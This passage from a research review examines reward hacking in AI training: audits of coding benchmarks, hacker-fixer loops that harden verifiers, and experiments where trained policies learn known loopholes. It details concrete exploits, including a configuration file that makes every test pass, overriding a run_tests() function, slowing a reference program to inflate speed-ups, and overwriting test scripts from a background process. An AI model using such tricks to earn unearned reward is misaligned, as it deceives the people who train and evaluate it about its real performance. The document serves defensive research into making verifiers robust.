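The standards are stricter because a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may still be a valid solution, especially if the difference concerns something the bug report doesn't cover. But language models wrote the test inputs for the comparison and may have missed some real differences. The 22% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

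The last row is the closest to a policy's position, since a policy in training does not see the gold patch. False alarms were also common there. Of the 91 passing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing the gold patch, 28, or nearly a third, were the real fix rather than exploits. The model may have memorised fixes from this well-known benchmark, or repairing the bug may have been the shortest way to pass the tests.

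Rajan ran a smaller audit on R2E-Gym, a collection of programming tasks made for reinforcement learning. The first version reported that 4 of 16 usable tasks accepted a wrong patch after one attempt each. The revised version gives a range of 2 to 4, because the exploit files had not been saved and the labels are based on the attacker's stated intent.

Asking a model to read the code is not a reliable substitute for running it. In the same study, a judge model read newly written tests and decided whether each would block a known exploit. Of 92 tests it approved, running them gave a conclusive result for 61, and only 31 of those worked. The other 30 either rejected the correct solution or accepted the exploit.

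### Why leaderboards cannot validate an audit

If hackable tasks give away undeserved credit, models should do better on them. The first version of Rajan's study tested this with results from 134 model submissions. Models scored 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on the others, after adjustment for how difficult human programmers considered each task. The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions, which appeared to strongly confirm the audit.

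But all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 flagged tasks happened to be easier than the rest, nearly every model would do better on them for that reason alone, and adding more models would not correct for this. In the revised version, Rajan flagged tasks at random and found a gap at least as large 8% of the time. Removing the three false alarms reduced the gap to 7.6 points.

When shown part of the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5 flagged 28 tasks in its first run, which gave a gap of 28.6 points. Random flags almost never produced a gap that large. However, flagging all 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had passed, honestly or not, gave a gap of 27.1 points, so most of the difference seems to reflect how easy a task is to pass. Honest models score high on easy tasks, and attackers can also get patches accepted on them. When Rajan combined three attack runs and adjusted for how easy the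 tasks were, a modest effect of weak tests remained (p = 0.014).

Each claim in an audit has to be checked individually, because a correlation with model scores can look convincing even when a fifth of the flagged tasks are false alarms.

### Searching with the source code

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, tested how much a verifier-aware search can find. Their system, BenchJack, directs the coding agent Claude Code through three stages:

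1. The agent sets up the benchmark and works out how it scores answers and where the scoring code handles data that the tested model controls.
2. It searches for eight classes of flaw, such as answers stored where the tested model can read them, or a judge model that obeys instructions hidden in an answer. Conventional code-analysis tools help with patterns that are easy to specify.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it and revises it to earn the highest possible score without solving any task.

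The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point. It may use only information and actions available to a model taking the benchmark. The source code helps the agent find the exploit, but the exploit must work without it.

BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks in the study and nearly perfect scores on nine. For SWE-bench Verified, the exploit adds a nine-line configuration file to the project. The testing program automatically loads this file, which changes every test result to a pass. One flaw of this kind affects all 500 tasks.

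The ten exploits are well supported, since a high score earned without solving anything is direct evidence of a loophole. The study's other headline figure, 219 distinct flaws, is weaker evidence because BenchJack identified the flaws itself and some cannot be exploited alone. For example, BenchJack counts unnecessary internet access as a flaw, but the access is harmless if nothing useful is online. The main results do not include a false-alarm rate for the 219 flaws.

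### Searching without a model

An audit can be done without a language model. *Fuzzing* is a standard way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used it on verifiers for arithmetic answers, short programs and structured commands that call software tools. A program altered answers in systematic ways, for instance by making them state two contradictory results. Two verifiers, one with deliberate bugs and one that was stricter, then scored every answer. An answer was a candidate exploit if the buggy verifier accepted it and the stricter one rejected it.

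The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray planted the bugs and designed the alterations to trigger them, so these rates don't indicate how common such bugs are in practice. In a more informative test on existing software, math-verify, an open-source checker of mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong. All ten mentioned the right number in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. They are false positives only if the task requires a marked answer.

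A verifier can look safe for the wrong reason. A checker called jsonschema rejected all 80 wrong commands, but only because it could not parse any of them to check their content.

Ray also measured how quickly a search guided only by rewards would find an exploit. The search found one within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and within four in all of them. But it chose from a small, fixed set of answer templates that included exploits, so a policy that writes free text could take far longer.

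Simple alterations to correct outputs can still expose flaws that a reasoning attacker misses. In the revised version of the code audit, Rajan tested graders for scientific tasks by damaging correct outputs, for example by rescaling numbers or deleting values. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted a clearly wrong output. One gave full reward even when every location in a results table had been replaced by "not a number", because it checked only the number of rows and one other column. Sonnet 5.5 had attacked the same benchmark for up to an hour per task without seeing the tests, and earned no reward on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Those tasks included four of the five whose graders accepted a wrong output. This supports the theoretical point that a designer relying on reasoning will miss flaws that have no obvious explanation.

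### A count without a denominator

An audit that reports 219 flaws doesn't establish how many exist in total. The count also depends on how the auditors divide up the flaws. BenchJack's configuration-file exploit works on 500 tasks but counts as one finding, the same as a mistake in a single task's tests.

Auditors know how many tasks they attacked, but they count a task as hackable only if their attacker succeeded with the access and attempts it had. Changing the attacker, its access or the number of attempts can greatly change the share of hackable tasks. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* gave each attacker three blind attempts per task before making any repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 69% and Claude Opus 5 87%. When they could read the verifier's source code, all three hacked at least 95%. BenchJack, which also read the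 source, hacked nearly all of Terminal Bench's 89 tasks, although the first audit had flagged only 13 or 14.

Newer benchmarks may be more robust. Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 62 tasks from Terminal Bench 4.1 and confirmed hacks on only two, both found when the model could see the verifier. But the model had only one attempt per task in each setting, so this count is also a lower bound.

Repeating an audit gives some idea of how much a single run misses. In Rajan's study, Sonnet 5.5 flagged 28 SWE-bench tasks in one run and 35 in at least one of three runs, so the single run missed at least a fifth of what the model could find. Of the 35 tasks, 29 appeared in two or more runs, which suggests that further runs would add only a few, though they would not reveal loopholes the attacker consistently misses.

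Another test is to repair the known flaws and search again. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, the original exploits almost completely stopped working. BenchJack then found new ones, and patching cut the hack rate by more than half on only four benchmarks. Many of the others ran the tested model and the scoring code in the same environment, and no small repair could separate the two.

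Researchers who plant flaws themselves know how many there are to find. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two loopholes to existing tasks, a hidden solution and readable tests. A search can then be scored by the percentage of planted flaws it finds, but that percentage may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted. To measure discovery parity, the search has to be scored against the exploits that a policy would come to use. Auditors can learn what those are only by training a policy, as the forecasting studies discussed later do.

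### From an exploit that exists to one a policy learns

A real exploit matters in training only if the policy writes it often enough. Attack runs are weak evidence of how often a policy will do so, because the attackers were told to cheat.

Rajan compared attacks with ordinary attempts on DeepSWE 1.1, another programming benchmark. Sonnet 5.5 could hack 9 of 112 tasks when asked to. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches from ordinary attempts by five leading models. Of these, 542 differed from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the task. Two judge models agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all the patches examined. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, used different models, runs and criteria, and rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. Estimates of how often models receive undeserved reward are therefore very uncertain.

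Even a rate of 0.9% could matter in training. If half the answers in a run of 76,800 passed, about 350 of them would be wrong but rewarded. Whether the policy learned from them would probably depend on what they had in common. A patch that overlooks one special case in one task gives the policy little to reuse elsewhere, whereas a configuration file that turns every failed test into a pass would work throughout the benchmark.

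The code audit includes one comparison with a trained policy, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on R2E-Gym. The agent solved 43% of the 14 SWE-bench tasks that the first version had flagged and 29% of the rest. With so few flagged tasks, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The agent had also trained on a different set of tasks, so even a larger difference would be weak evidence of which loopholes training teaches.

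Some exploits may be easy to find with the source code and hard to find without it. Zhong and colleagues describe one in KernelBench, where models write code for graphics processors and the reward depends on how much faster that code runs than a reference program. An attacker that had read the verifier slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, which produced a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Attackers with source access found this exploit twice while the researchers were hardening the benchmark, but no attacker found it in 49 blind attempts on the same task. A policy without source access might therefore never learn it, although 49 attempts are too few to rule out that it could appear in tens of thousands.

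Zhong and colleagues argue that an auditor is unlikely to miss what a policy of the same model generation would find, because models trained on similar data tend to think of the same exploits. This argument is reasonable for exploits that a model has to think of, but weaker for flaws that a policy can reach by making ordinary mistakes. For example, one of the science graders in Rajan's audit accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high, so a policy could earn that reward through a simple scaling error.

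## Repair contests: whether a weaker model can close loopholes before a stronger one uses them

An audit protects a training run only if someone repairs the flaws it reports. In a repair contest, a weaker model finds and repairs loopholes in a verifier, and a stronger model then attacks the repaired version. This is harder for the weaker model than facing an equally capable opponent. Two overlapping teams ran large repair contests in 2026, and the weaker model often did well. However, the contests tested the repairs against models told to cheat rather than policies in training.

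### The hacker–fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues divide the work among three language models, a *hacker*, a *fixer* and a *solver*. They keep only tasks that the solver can do honestly within four attempts. The loop then runs as follows:

1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It has three attempts per round, and after each failure it can read a summary of what went wrong. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust.
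2. **Patch.** The fixer reads a record of the successful attack and edits the verifier or its environment to block it. If the hacker in fact solved the task honestly, the fixer can say so and leave the verifier alone.
3. **Check.** The solver attempts the task honestly against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer the failure.
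4. **Repeat.** The hacker attacks the new version, for up to ten rounds.

The check keeps the fixer from simply rejecting everything, and the repetition is necessary because blocking one exploit often leaves another open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, which tests a later version of the loop, gives an example from KernelBench. The task is to write a faster graphics-processor program for averaging a large array. The loop made five repairs:

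| Attack | Repair |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the saved correct answers with zeros, then return zeros | Transfer only the submitted program to the verifier |
| Read the saved correct answers | Run the submission before the answers exist |
| Alter the reference program | Run the submission without permission to change it |
| Return correct answers during the correctness check and zeros during timing | Check the output of every timed call |
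| Compute the answer once and return the stored copy in every timed call | Use a new input for each call |

The next three attacks failed, so the loop labelled the task robust. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then found another exploit. The exploit did the real work on the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial operations, which were all that the verifier timed. The label "robust" therefore means only that the loop's own hacker model failed three times in a row.

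### Advantages given to the weaker side

The hacker can read the verifier's source code, so it can tailor its search to the verifier. This helped on KernelBench task 046, where hackers with source access twice found an exploit that slows the reference program, while 49 blind attempts missed it. The reported speed-up is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, so an attacker can raise it by slowing the reference as well as by speeding up the submission. One hacker with source access searched Python's list of live objects for the reference program and made it do pointless matrix multiplications before each timed call.

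Zhong and colleagues point out that a blind attacker could have reached the same idea by thinking about how speed-ups are calculated. Even with no successes in 49 attempts, a blind attacker's true success rate could be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). The case shows how source access helps, but measuring its value requires the ablations described below, which remove one part of the method at a time. The hacker also had instructions to ignore exploits that nobody could plausibly find without the source. Patching those would be a poor use of the fixer's time if policies train without seeing the verifier.

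In the June version of the loop, the fixers also share repairs. Tasks in one benchmark often use the same testing code, so fixers working separately would waste effort rediscovering the same patch. Each fixer adds any repair that isn't specific to its own task to a common pool, and fixers on other tasks adopt it. During a run on KernelBench's 100 basic tasks, the pool received 171 contributions from 45 tasks. The final verifier for task 001 contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Sharing lets one insight close a whole class of loopholes, which was very valuable to a designer in the sampling model.

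The October version adds a separate grading sandbox. Terminal Bench originally ran its tests in the same environment where the agent had worked, so an agent could replace a program the tests relied on, such as the Python interpreter, with one that always reported success. The new method runs a known good solution in a disposable environment, records which files the solution changes, and uses this record to list the outputs the verifier needs. Only the listed files then pass from an agent's environment into a fresh sandbox containing the verifier. The fixer can shorten or correct the list in later rounds.

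Separation removes many opportunities for tampering whether or not anyone has thought of them, so it doesn't require a search for loopholes. Wang and colleagues found that such design choices mattered in their repair loop. Three rounds of repair brought the hack rate close to zero on benchmarks with a good initial design.

### The June results

In June, Gemini 3 Flash acted as both hacker and fixer. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired verifiers without seeing their source code. In *hinted* attacks it received a description of a known exploit, and in *unhinted* attacks it had to find its own. The table gives the share of honest attempts that passed and the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts in which a model told to cheat earned the reward.

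| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, unhinted attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, hinted attacks | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, unhinted attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, hinted attacks | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

After the repairs, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from a different developer, also fell from 61% to 0% when it attacked KernelBench without hints. A weaker model's repairs can therefore stop stronger models, including one unlikely to share all its tendencies.

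The KernelBench result has two limitations. The researchers measured it only on task 001, which is reasonable because all the basic tasks share one verifier, but it means they in effect tested a single verifier. They also generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each repaired version. They argue that this makes no difference because a blind attacker that never receives its score would submit the same program anyway. That is true of their attackers, but training changes a policy in response to its score.

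The loop's final verifier for task 001 also rejected every honest solution. To save effort, the researchers had replaced the solver on KernelBench with one fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard method of submitting GPU code, so it still passed after the fixer had blocked that method along with the exploits. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would accept it. This raised the pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts from 0% to 98%, and all the attacks still failed. When the same change was applied to the round 5 verifier, the success rate of unhinted attacks rose from 0% to 61%. Much of the verifier's apparent security in round 5 had therefore come from rejecting almost everything, but this was no longer the case by round 8.

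The hinted attacks on KernelBench are more relevant to trained policies, because some of the 15 exploits came from reports on models trained by reinforcement learning. In one such report, on CUDA-L1, 82 of 250 submissions moved the real work to a separate queue that the timer did not measure. The repaired verifier blocked every attack of this kind. In at least these cases, a designer that had not trained on the reward closed loopholes that policies had used. But the exploits were public before the hardening began, and Gemini 3 Flash's training data may have included descriptions of them. The test is therefore better evidence of whether a model can block known exploits than of whether it would have foreseen them.

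On Terminal Bench, where people had proposed all eight hinted exploits, the repairs were much less effective. The most successful exploit leaves a background process running that waits for the test script to appear and then overwrites it. It worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% after. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such exploits require creative steps that current models tend to miss, and that repairs work better against the exploits models think of themselves. This fits their argument, mentioned among the audits, that similar models tend to think of the same exploits.

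Changing the verifier cannot close some of the remaining loopholes. In one task, the agent must destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can distinguish the two. Some repairs also rejected honest work. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different objective.

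### The October results

The October contest used GPT-5.6 Luna to harden 102 Terminal Bench tasks over 15 rounds. It replaced the single honest attempt with three checks. A model reviewed whether each patch changed the meaning of the task, the verifier had to accept a stored collection of honest solutions, and a new solver had to complete the task without seeing the source code. Three stronger models then attacked each task three times in each condition. An attack counted only if a judge model confirmed it was a hack.

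The table gives the success rate per attempt for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker:

| State of the verifiers | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Attacks with source code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate sandbox, no repairs | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
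| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

More than two-thirds of the fall in unhinted success came from the separate sandbox, before any model had attacked or repaired the verifiers. The sandbox was even more effective against the hinted exploits, the same eight that had largely survived the June repairs despite a long search for individual loopholes. All eight tamper with programs that the tests use, and the sandbox, a simple design change, puts most of those programs out of reach.

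The sandbox hardly affected attackers that could read the source code. Repeated repairs reduced their success rate by 33 percentage points, but Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts and on 73 of the 102 tasks. Its success rate was still falling at the end, by a little under one point per round. At that rate, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds, and progress would probably slow well before then. The success rate without hints had almost stopped falling by round 5.

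The other attackers did less well, but the pattern was similar. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 43.5% to 7.8% without source code and from 82.4% to 49.3% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 23.2% to 8.2% without source code and from 83.3% to 40.2% with it. The researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common loopholes are in the benchmark as a whole.

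*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* also reports results for 155 automatically generated SETA tasks, which resemble the environments that designer models now write for training. Luna's repairs and the separate sandbox cut the success rate of Opus 5's unhinted attacks from 90.1% to 35.1%, but Opus 5 still hacked half of the tasks at least once in three unhinted attempts. On 53 KernelBench tasks, which GPT-5.6 Terra hardened instead of Luna, Opus 5's unhinted attacks never succeeded, but attacks with source code still succeeded 81.1% of the time. A zero success rate in unhinted attacks, like the one in June, therefore does not rule out many remaining loopholes.

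### The measured value of verifier access

The ablations show what each part of the October method contributed. All the figures are for Opus 5 on the same 102 tasks.

| Hardening method | Unhinted attacks | Attacks with source code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Hacker cannot read the verifier | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Fixer cannot change the list of transferred files | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
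| No separate sandbox | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| One repair, with checks for honest solutions | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without those checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Full number of rounds, without those checks | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Giving the repair loop access to the verifier's source helps even when the eventual attacker has no such access. Starting from the separated sandbox, a loop with source access reduced unhinted success by 18 points, compared with 4.3 points for a blind loop. The blind loop made no further progress after round 5. More attempts would probably have added little, because its hacker seems to have been prone to missing certain exploits however many times it sampled.

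The June ablations on KernelBench support the same conclusion. Without source access or the shared pool, the loop classified task 001 as robust after two rounds, yet Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of unhinted attacks, the same rate as before any repair. Source access alone reduced that rate to 0%. The pool alone reduced it to 6%, presumably because a hundred tasks shared one verifier, so the fixers had many chances to learn about the same flaws.

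A designer that doesn't understand how a verifier fails can make it worse. This happened on the more varied tasks of Terminal Bench, where the pool did not make up for a blind hacker. Hinted attacks succeeded 56% of the time after a blind loop with a pool, up from 52% before it. When a judge removed doubtful hacks, the increase was larger and statistically significant (p = 0.002). Zhong and colleagues think the repairs added machinery that the attackers could then exploit.

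Repeating the repairs has a separate benefit. In the one-repair method, the hacker made up to 45 attacks on the unrepaired verifier, and the fixer then wrote a single patch. The version of this method that also protected honest solutions is the fairest comparison with the full method, and attacks with source code succeeded against it 83.3% of the time. Without that protection the rate was 72.5%, but partly because the verifier rejected honest work. In a task based on the Astropy software library, both methods added new tests, but only the repeated loop revealed that a submission could disable those tests by replacing a comparison function they depended on. Opus 5 then hacked the one-repair version in all three attempts and the repeatedly repaired version in none.

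However, the full method cost about $153 in model calls, six times as much as the one-repair method, so the comparison does not separate the effect of repetition from that of extra computation. The full method cost $1.45 per task, which is unlikely to stop designers from using it.

### What the contests say about parity

Good information and repeated search can offset a gap in capability. Luna is weaker than Opus 5, but it could read each verifier and attack it again after every repair, whereas Opus 5 had three attempts without seeing the source. When Opus 5 could also read the source, on most tasks it found exploits that Luna had missed, so Luna's success depended heavily on knowing more than its opponent. This suggests that a weaker designer may foresee what a poorly informed policy would find, but that matching the policy's capability may not be enough if the policy is well informed.

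A policy falls between these two kinds of attacker. It usually cannot read the verifier, but it receives a score after every attempt and may make millions of attempts. An exploit that works once in 100 attempts will escape a test of three attempts 97% of the time. A policy that produced it at the same rate would be rewarded for it at least once in about 15% of groups of 16 answers. In another October result, 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 had hacked across the three benchmarks before hardening survived three blind attacks afterwards, but many of them may still have loopholes that a longer search would find.

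Like the audits, the contests may overstate the danger because the attackers were told to cheat. The two biases work in opposite directions, and prompted attacks alone are not enough to determine which is larger.

### Training a policy on repaired verifiers

Neither contest included training a policy on the repaired verifiers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* leaves this to future work, along with continuing the loop while the policy improves. Continuing it may be essential if, as Lu and colleagues argue, new weaknesses appear during training. A patch may also close only the shallow form of an exploit. A few other studies have trained policies on verifiers repaired in different ways.

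*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two sets of tests for the same 250 short programming tasks. The original set had about three tests per task, and the hardened set had about 105, generated automatically. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on each set, with five runs per set. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and the hardened tests removed this inflation. But on new tasks, the models trained with the hardened tests did only 0.20 points better, and the true average advantage was probably below 0.75 points.

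The policy had not learned to exploit the weak tests. Wrong programs earned a steady share of the reward from the first training steps, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of errors. These looked like ordinary mistakes that passed because there were too few tests, not attempts to tamper with the grader. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs. The experiment suggests that repairing a verifier may help little when its loopholes reward scattered errors, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of exploits that work everywhere.

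In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied that difference in a much smaller setting. They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted two wrong answers, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. One patch made the verifier reject the shared answer, and another made it reject all the specific ones. Each patch closed 64 loopholes, one per problem, so the two would look equal in an audit that only counted loopholes.

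After training, the policy answered correctly 98.7% of the time with the first patch and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward did not reveal this gap, since it was at least 0.973 in every condition. The gap arises because all the problems share the same weights, so when a wrong answer is rejected on one problem, training makes it less likely on the others too. Training on the other 63 problems therefore works against a wrong answer that is accepted on only one, but nothing works against an answer that is accepted on all of them. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in the model's preliminary training and have not tested the effect on real language models. If it holds there, attack success rates measure a repair incompletely, because they count a flaw in one task's tests the same as one task's share of a flaw in the whole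 benchmark. A shared pool of repairs would then be more valuable than its effect on those rates suggests.

The closest large-scale case is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Before training, an agent searched the environments for exploits over several rounds, and the developers used its findings to make repairs. During the final run, audits detected reward hacking in fewer than 2% of attempts. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just below 2% would still mean nearly 500 hacks per step. For some programming tasks, a grading model also checked the attempts during training and cancelled the reward for confirmed use of leaked answers. Without a comparison run on unrepaired environments, the low rate can't be credited to the repairs alone.

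*Avalon-M1* (2026) also audited its environments before training, but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during the run. Some of these fixes were for broken tasks rather than loopholes.

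## Controlled training: how prompted and trained models find known loopholes

The attackers in the repair contests were all models told to cheat. In a controlled training experiment, researchers instead choose a reward with a known loophole, train a policy on it and record when the policy starts to exploit the loophole. One study also let the untrained model search the same rules with the same number of attempts, so it is the most direct evidence on whether training finds loopholes that prompting misses.

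### Prompted search and training on an equal budget

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated institutions, each with written rules, a role for the model and a scoring scheme. Thirty-two are based on real regulations with loopholes that later reforms addressed. The researchers removed the reforms and checked whether a model would find the loopholes again. Another 20 have planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model cannot rely on training data about real institutions.

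In a case based on airline contracts, the model plays a traveller who earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. One known loophole is hidden-city ticketing, where a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, then leaves the airport at the stopover.

The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote its plans in ordinary language. Gemini 3 Flash converted each plan into actions, worked out their effects from a description that the policy never saw, and calculated the score. It also turned successful exploits into new rules, or patches, that later plans had to obey. Each method had a budget of 60 plans per institution:

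- In best-of-N sampling, the untrained model wrote all 60 plans in one pass and never saw the patches.
- In iterative prompting, it wrote six plans in each of ten iterations and saw the growing list of patches.
- In evolutionary search, it combined and altered its highest-scoring plans.
- In reinforcement learning, it went through the same ten iterations as in iterative prompting, but a variant of GRPO updated its weights after each one.

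The table gives the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited, according to a judge model.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

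Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations. On the planted loopholes it did about as well as evolutionary search, and in the invented worlds it did worse than simply sampling 60 plans. Liu and colleagues suggest that a search that keeps adapting has more to gain on real regulations because each has several loopholes, while a planted case has little left to find once its main loophole is known.

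Iterative prompting and reinforcement learning differ only in the weight updates, so they are the cleanest pair to compare. The updates added 18 points on the real regulations but only 5 and 1 on the two planted sets. The patches alone didn't help an untrained model much, and on the real regulations it found fewer loopholes with them than without.

The prompted searches used the same model that training started from, so both sides began with equal capability. On the real regulations, the trained policy found more loopholes than any single prompted search, so each search must have missed some that the policy found. Several searches combined might have found them all. In the invented worlds, best-of-N sampling found more loopholes in total than the policy did, but it may still have missed some that the policy found.

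The policy's lead over best-of-N sampling on the real regulations is modest. It amounts to 24 out of 320 loopholes if each institution has ten known loopholes, which is consistent with the percentages. The choice of model mattered about as much. Four other models trained in the same way found only 46% to 52% of the loopholes, fewer than the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B found by sampling. The scoring also favours plans that list many tricks. In the airline case, one plan matched nine of the ten known loopholes. The judge agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs, but some of its errors gave credit to plans that merely did what a reform required.

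The study also doesn't compare the trained policy with a model that was given the scoring scheme and told to look for loopholes, which is the comparison that would matter most to a designer. The three prompted searches were told only to score highly, as the policy was. Liu and colleagues did ask the model directly for a loophole, but they left out the scoring scheme and used the replies only to measure how often it refused. A model that refuses to look for loopholes can't audit a reward, although the attackers in the audits and repair contests show that many models will do so.

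Comparing the methods on an equal budget shows which makes better use of each attempt. The result on real regulations suggests that a trained policy would have an advantage even without the extra attempts it usually gets, at least where a system of rules has many connected loopholes. However, 60 plans with ten updates is tiny compared with real training.

Training may also produce a policy that is better at finding loopholes, which a designer could use to search a new reward. Policies trained on the real regulations found more of the planted loopholes than policies trained on the planted cases themselves. The gap was more than 15 points at the best checkpoint, though picking the best checkpoint exaggerates the gain.

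### Patches that block only the wording

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 iterations on five of the real regulations. The policy found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each, while Gemini 3 Flash kept writing patches. In the cases based on drug patents and credit cards, the policy rephrased its plans to comply with the patches but kept the same exploit. Many patches prohibited the visible way of earning points but not the underlying mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash failed to close the loophole even after seeing the exploit, so reporting a flaw in time doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix it.

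The patches had some effect. Scores mostly peaked early, and in four of the five cases none of the plans in the final iteration passed. Either the patches had finally worked or they had begun to reject everything, a failure that the repair contests guard against by testing honest solutions. Changing the incentives had less effect. When the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring schemes by 20, the policy took longer to find its first exploit but still found most of the known loopholes.

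The study also asked the model to criticise the loopholes it had found during training, and it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It was fairly reliable when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, but poor when the exploit depended on procedural ambiguity or on how several institutions interact. A designer that screens plans for apparent cheating would probably miss the same kinds of exploit.

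### Overwriting the tests

In the other experiments, the researchers planted the loophole or chose it before training began, so the policy could not have found it before they did. These runs measure how quickly a policy finds a known flaw and what makes it find the flaw sooner. They provide little evidence about flaws that would surprise a designer.

The clearest case uses programming problems from the website LeetCode. A function named run_tests() checks each answer, but if an answer defines its own function with that name, the grader runs that one instead. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it. The setup's creators consider the loophole close to an ordinary engineering mistake, since it can occur whenever a grader loads its tests before running the model's code.

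Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. During GRPO training, it learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in about 79% of answers to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. A policy trained without the loophole hardly ever hacked.

These figures fit the sampling model fairly well. With 256 answers per step, a rate of 0.09% gives about one attempt every four steps, or 46 in a full run if the rate stays constant. In the puzzle experiments, the chance of learning was even at about 35 successful groups. A full run here may produce fewer than 46 such groups, because some attempts fail and attempts on the same problem share a group.

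A designer could have found this loophole in two ways. One was to read the grader's source code and ask what happens if an answer defines the same function. The other was to sample from the untrained model, since 4,000 answers would include at least one attempt 97% of the time. Deng and colleagues sampled much more heavily when they studied the same kind of loophole, drawing 1,024 answers to each problem before training.

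In some runs, hacking still rose to 0.9% even though a perfect detector removed every hack from the training updates. The detector did not remove correct answers that also replaced the tests, so training could still reinforce replacing them. A repair that withholds the reward for successful cheating may therefore leave the policy still performing most of the exploit.

### How rare can an exploit be?

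Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how an exploit's initial frequency affects how quickly it is discovered. The company, which provides tools for training models, had the small model Llama 3.2 1B write stories about an ancient forest. A hidden part of the reward was given for using one particular word. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 answers per step.

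| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The data show that an exploit visible in a small sample can take over within a few dozen training steps. They don't establish Prime Intellect's stronger conclusion that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. All the initial rates are consistent with counts from 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once. Its true rate could then be between 0.004% and 0.9% (at 95% confidence). None of the words was nearly as rare as one in a million, and in the puzzle experiments training sometimes made a rare action even rarer. EleutherAI's early-warning estimates and the exposure score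 of Lyu and colleagues, both covered in the next section, are attempts to turn such rates into forecasts.

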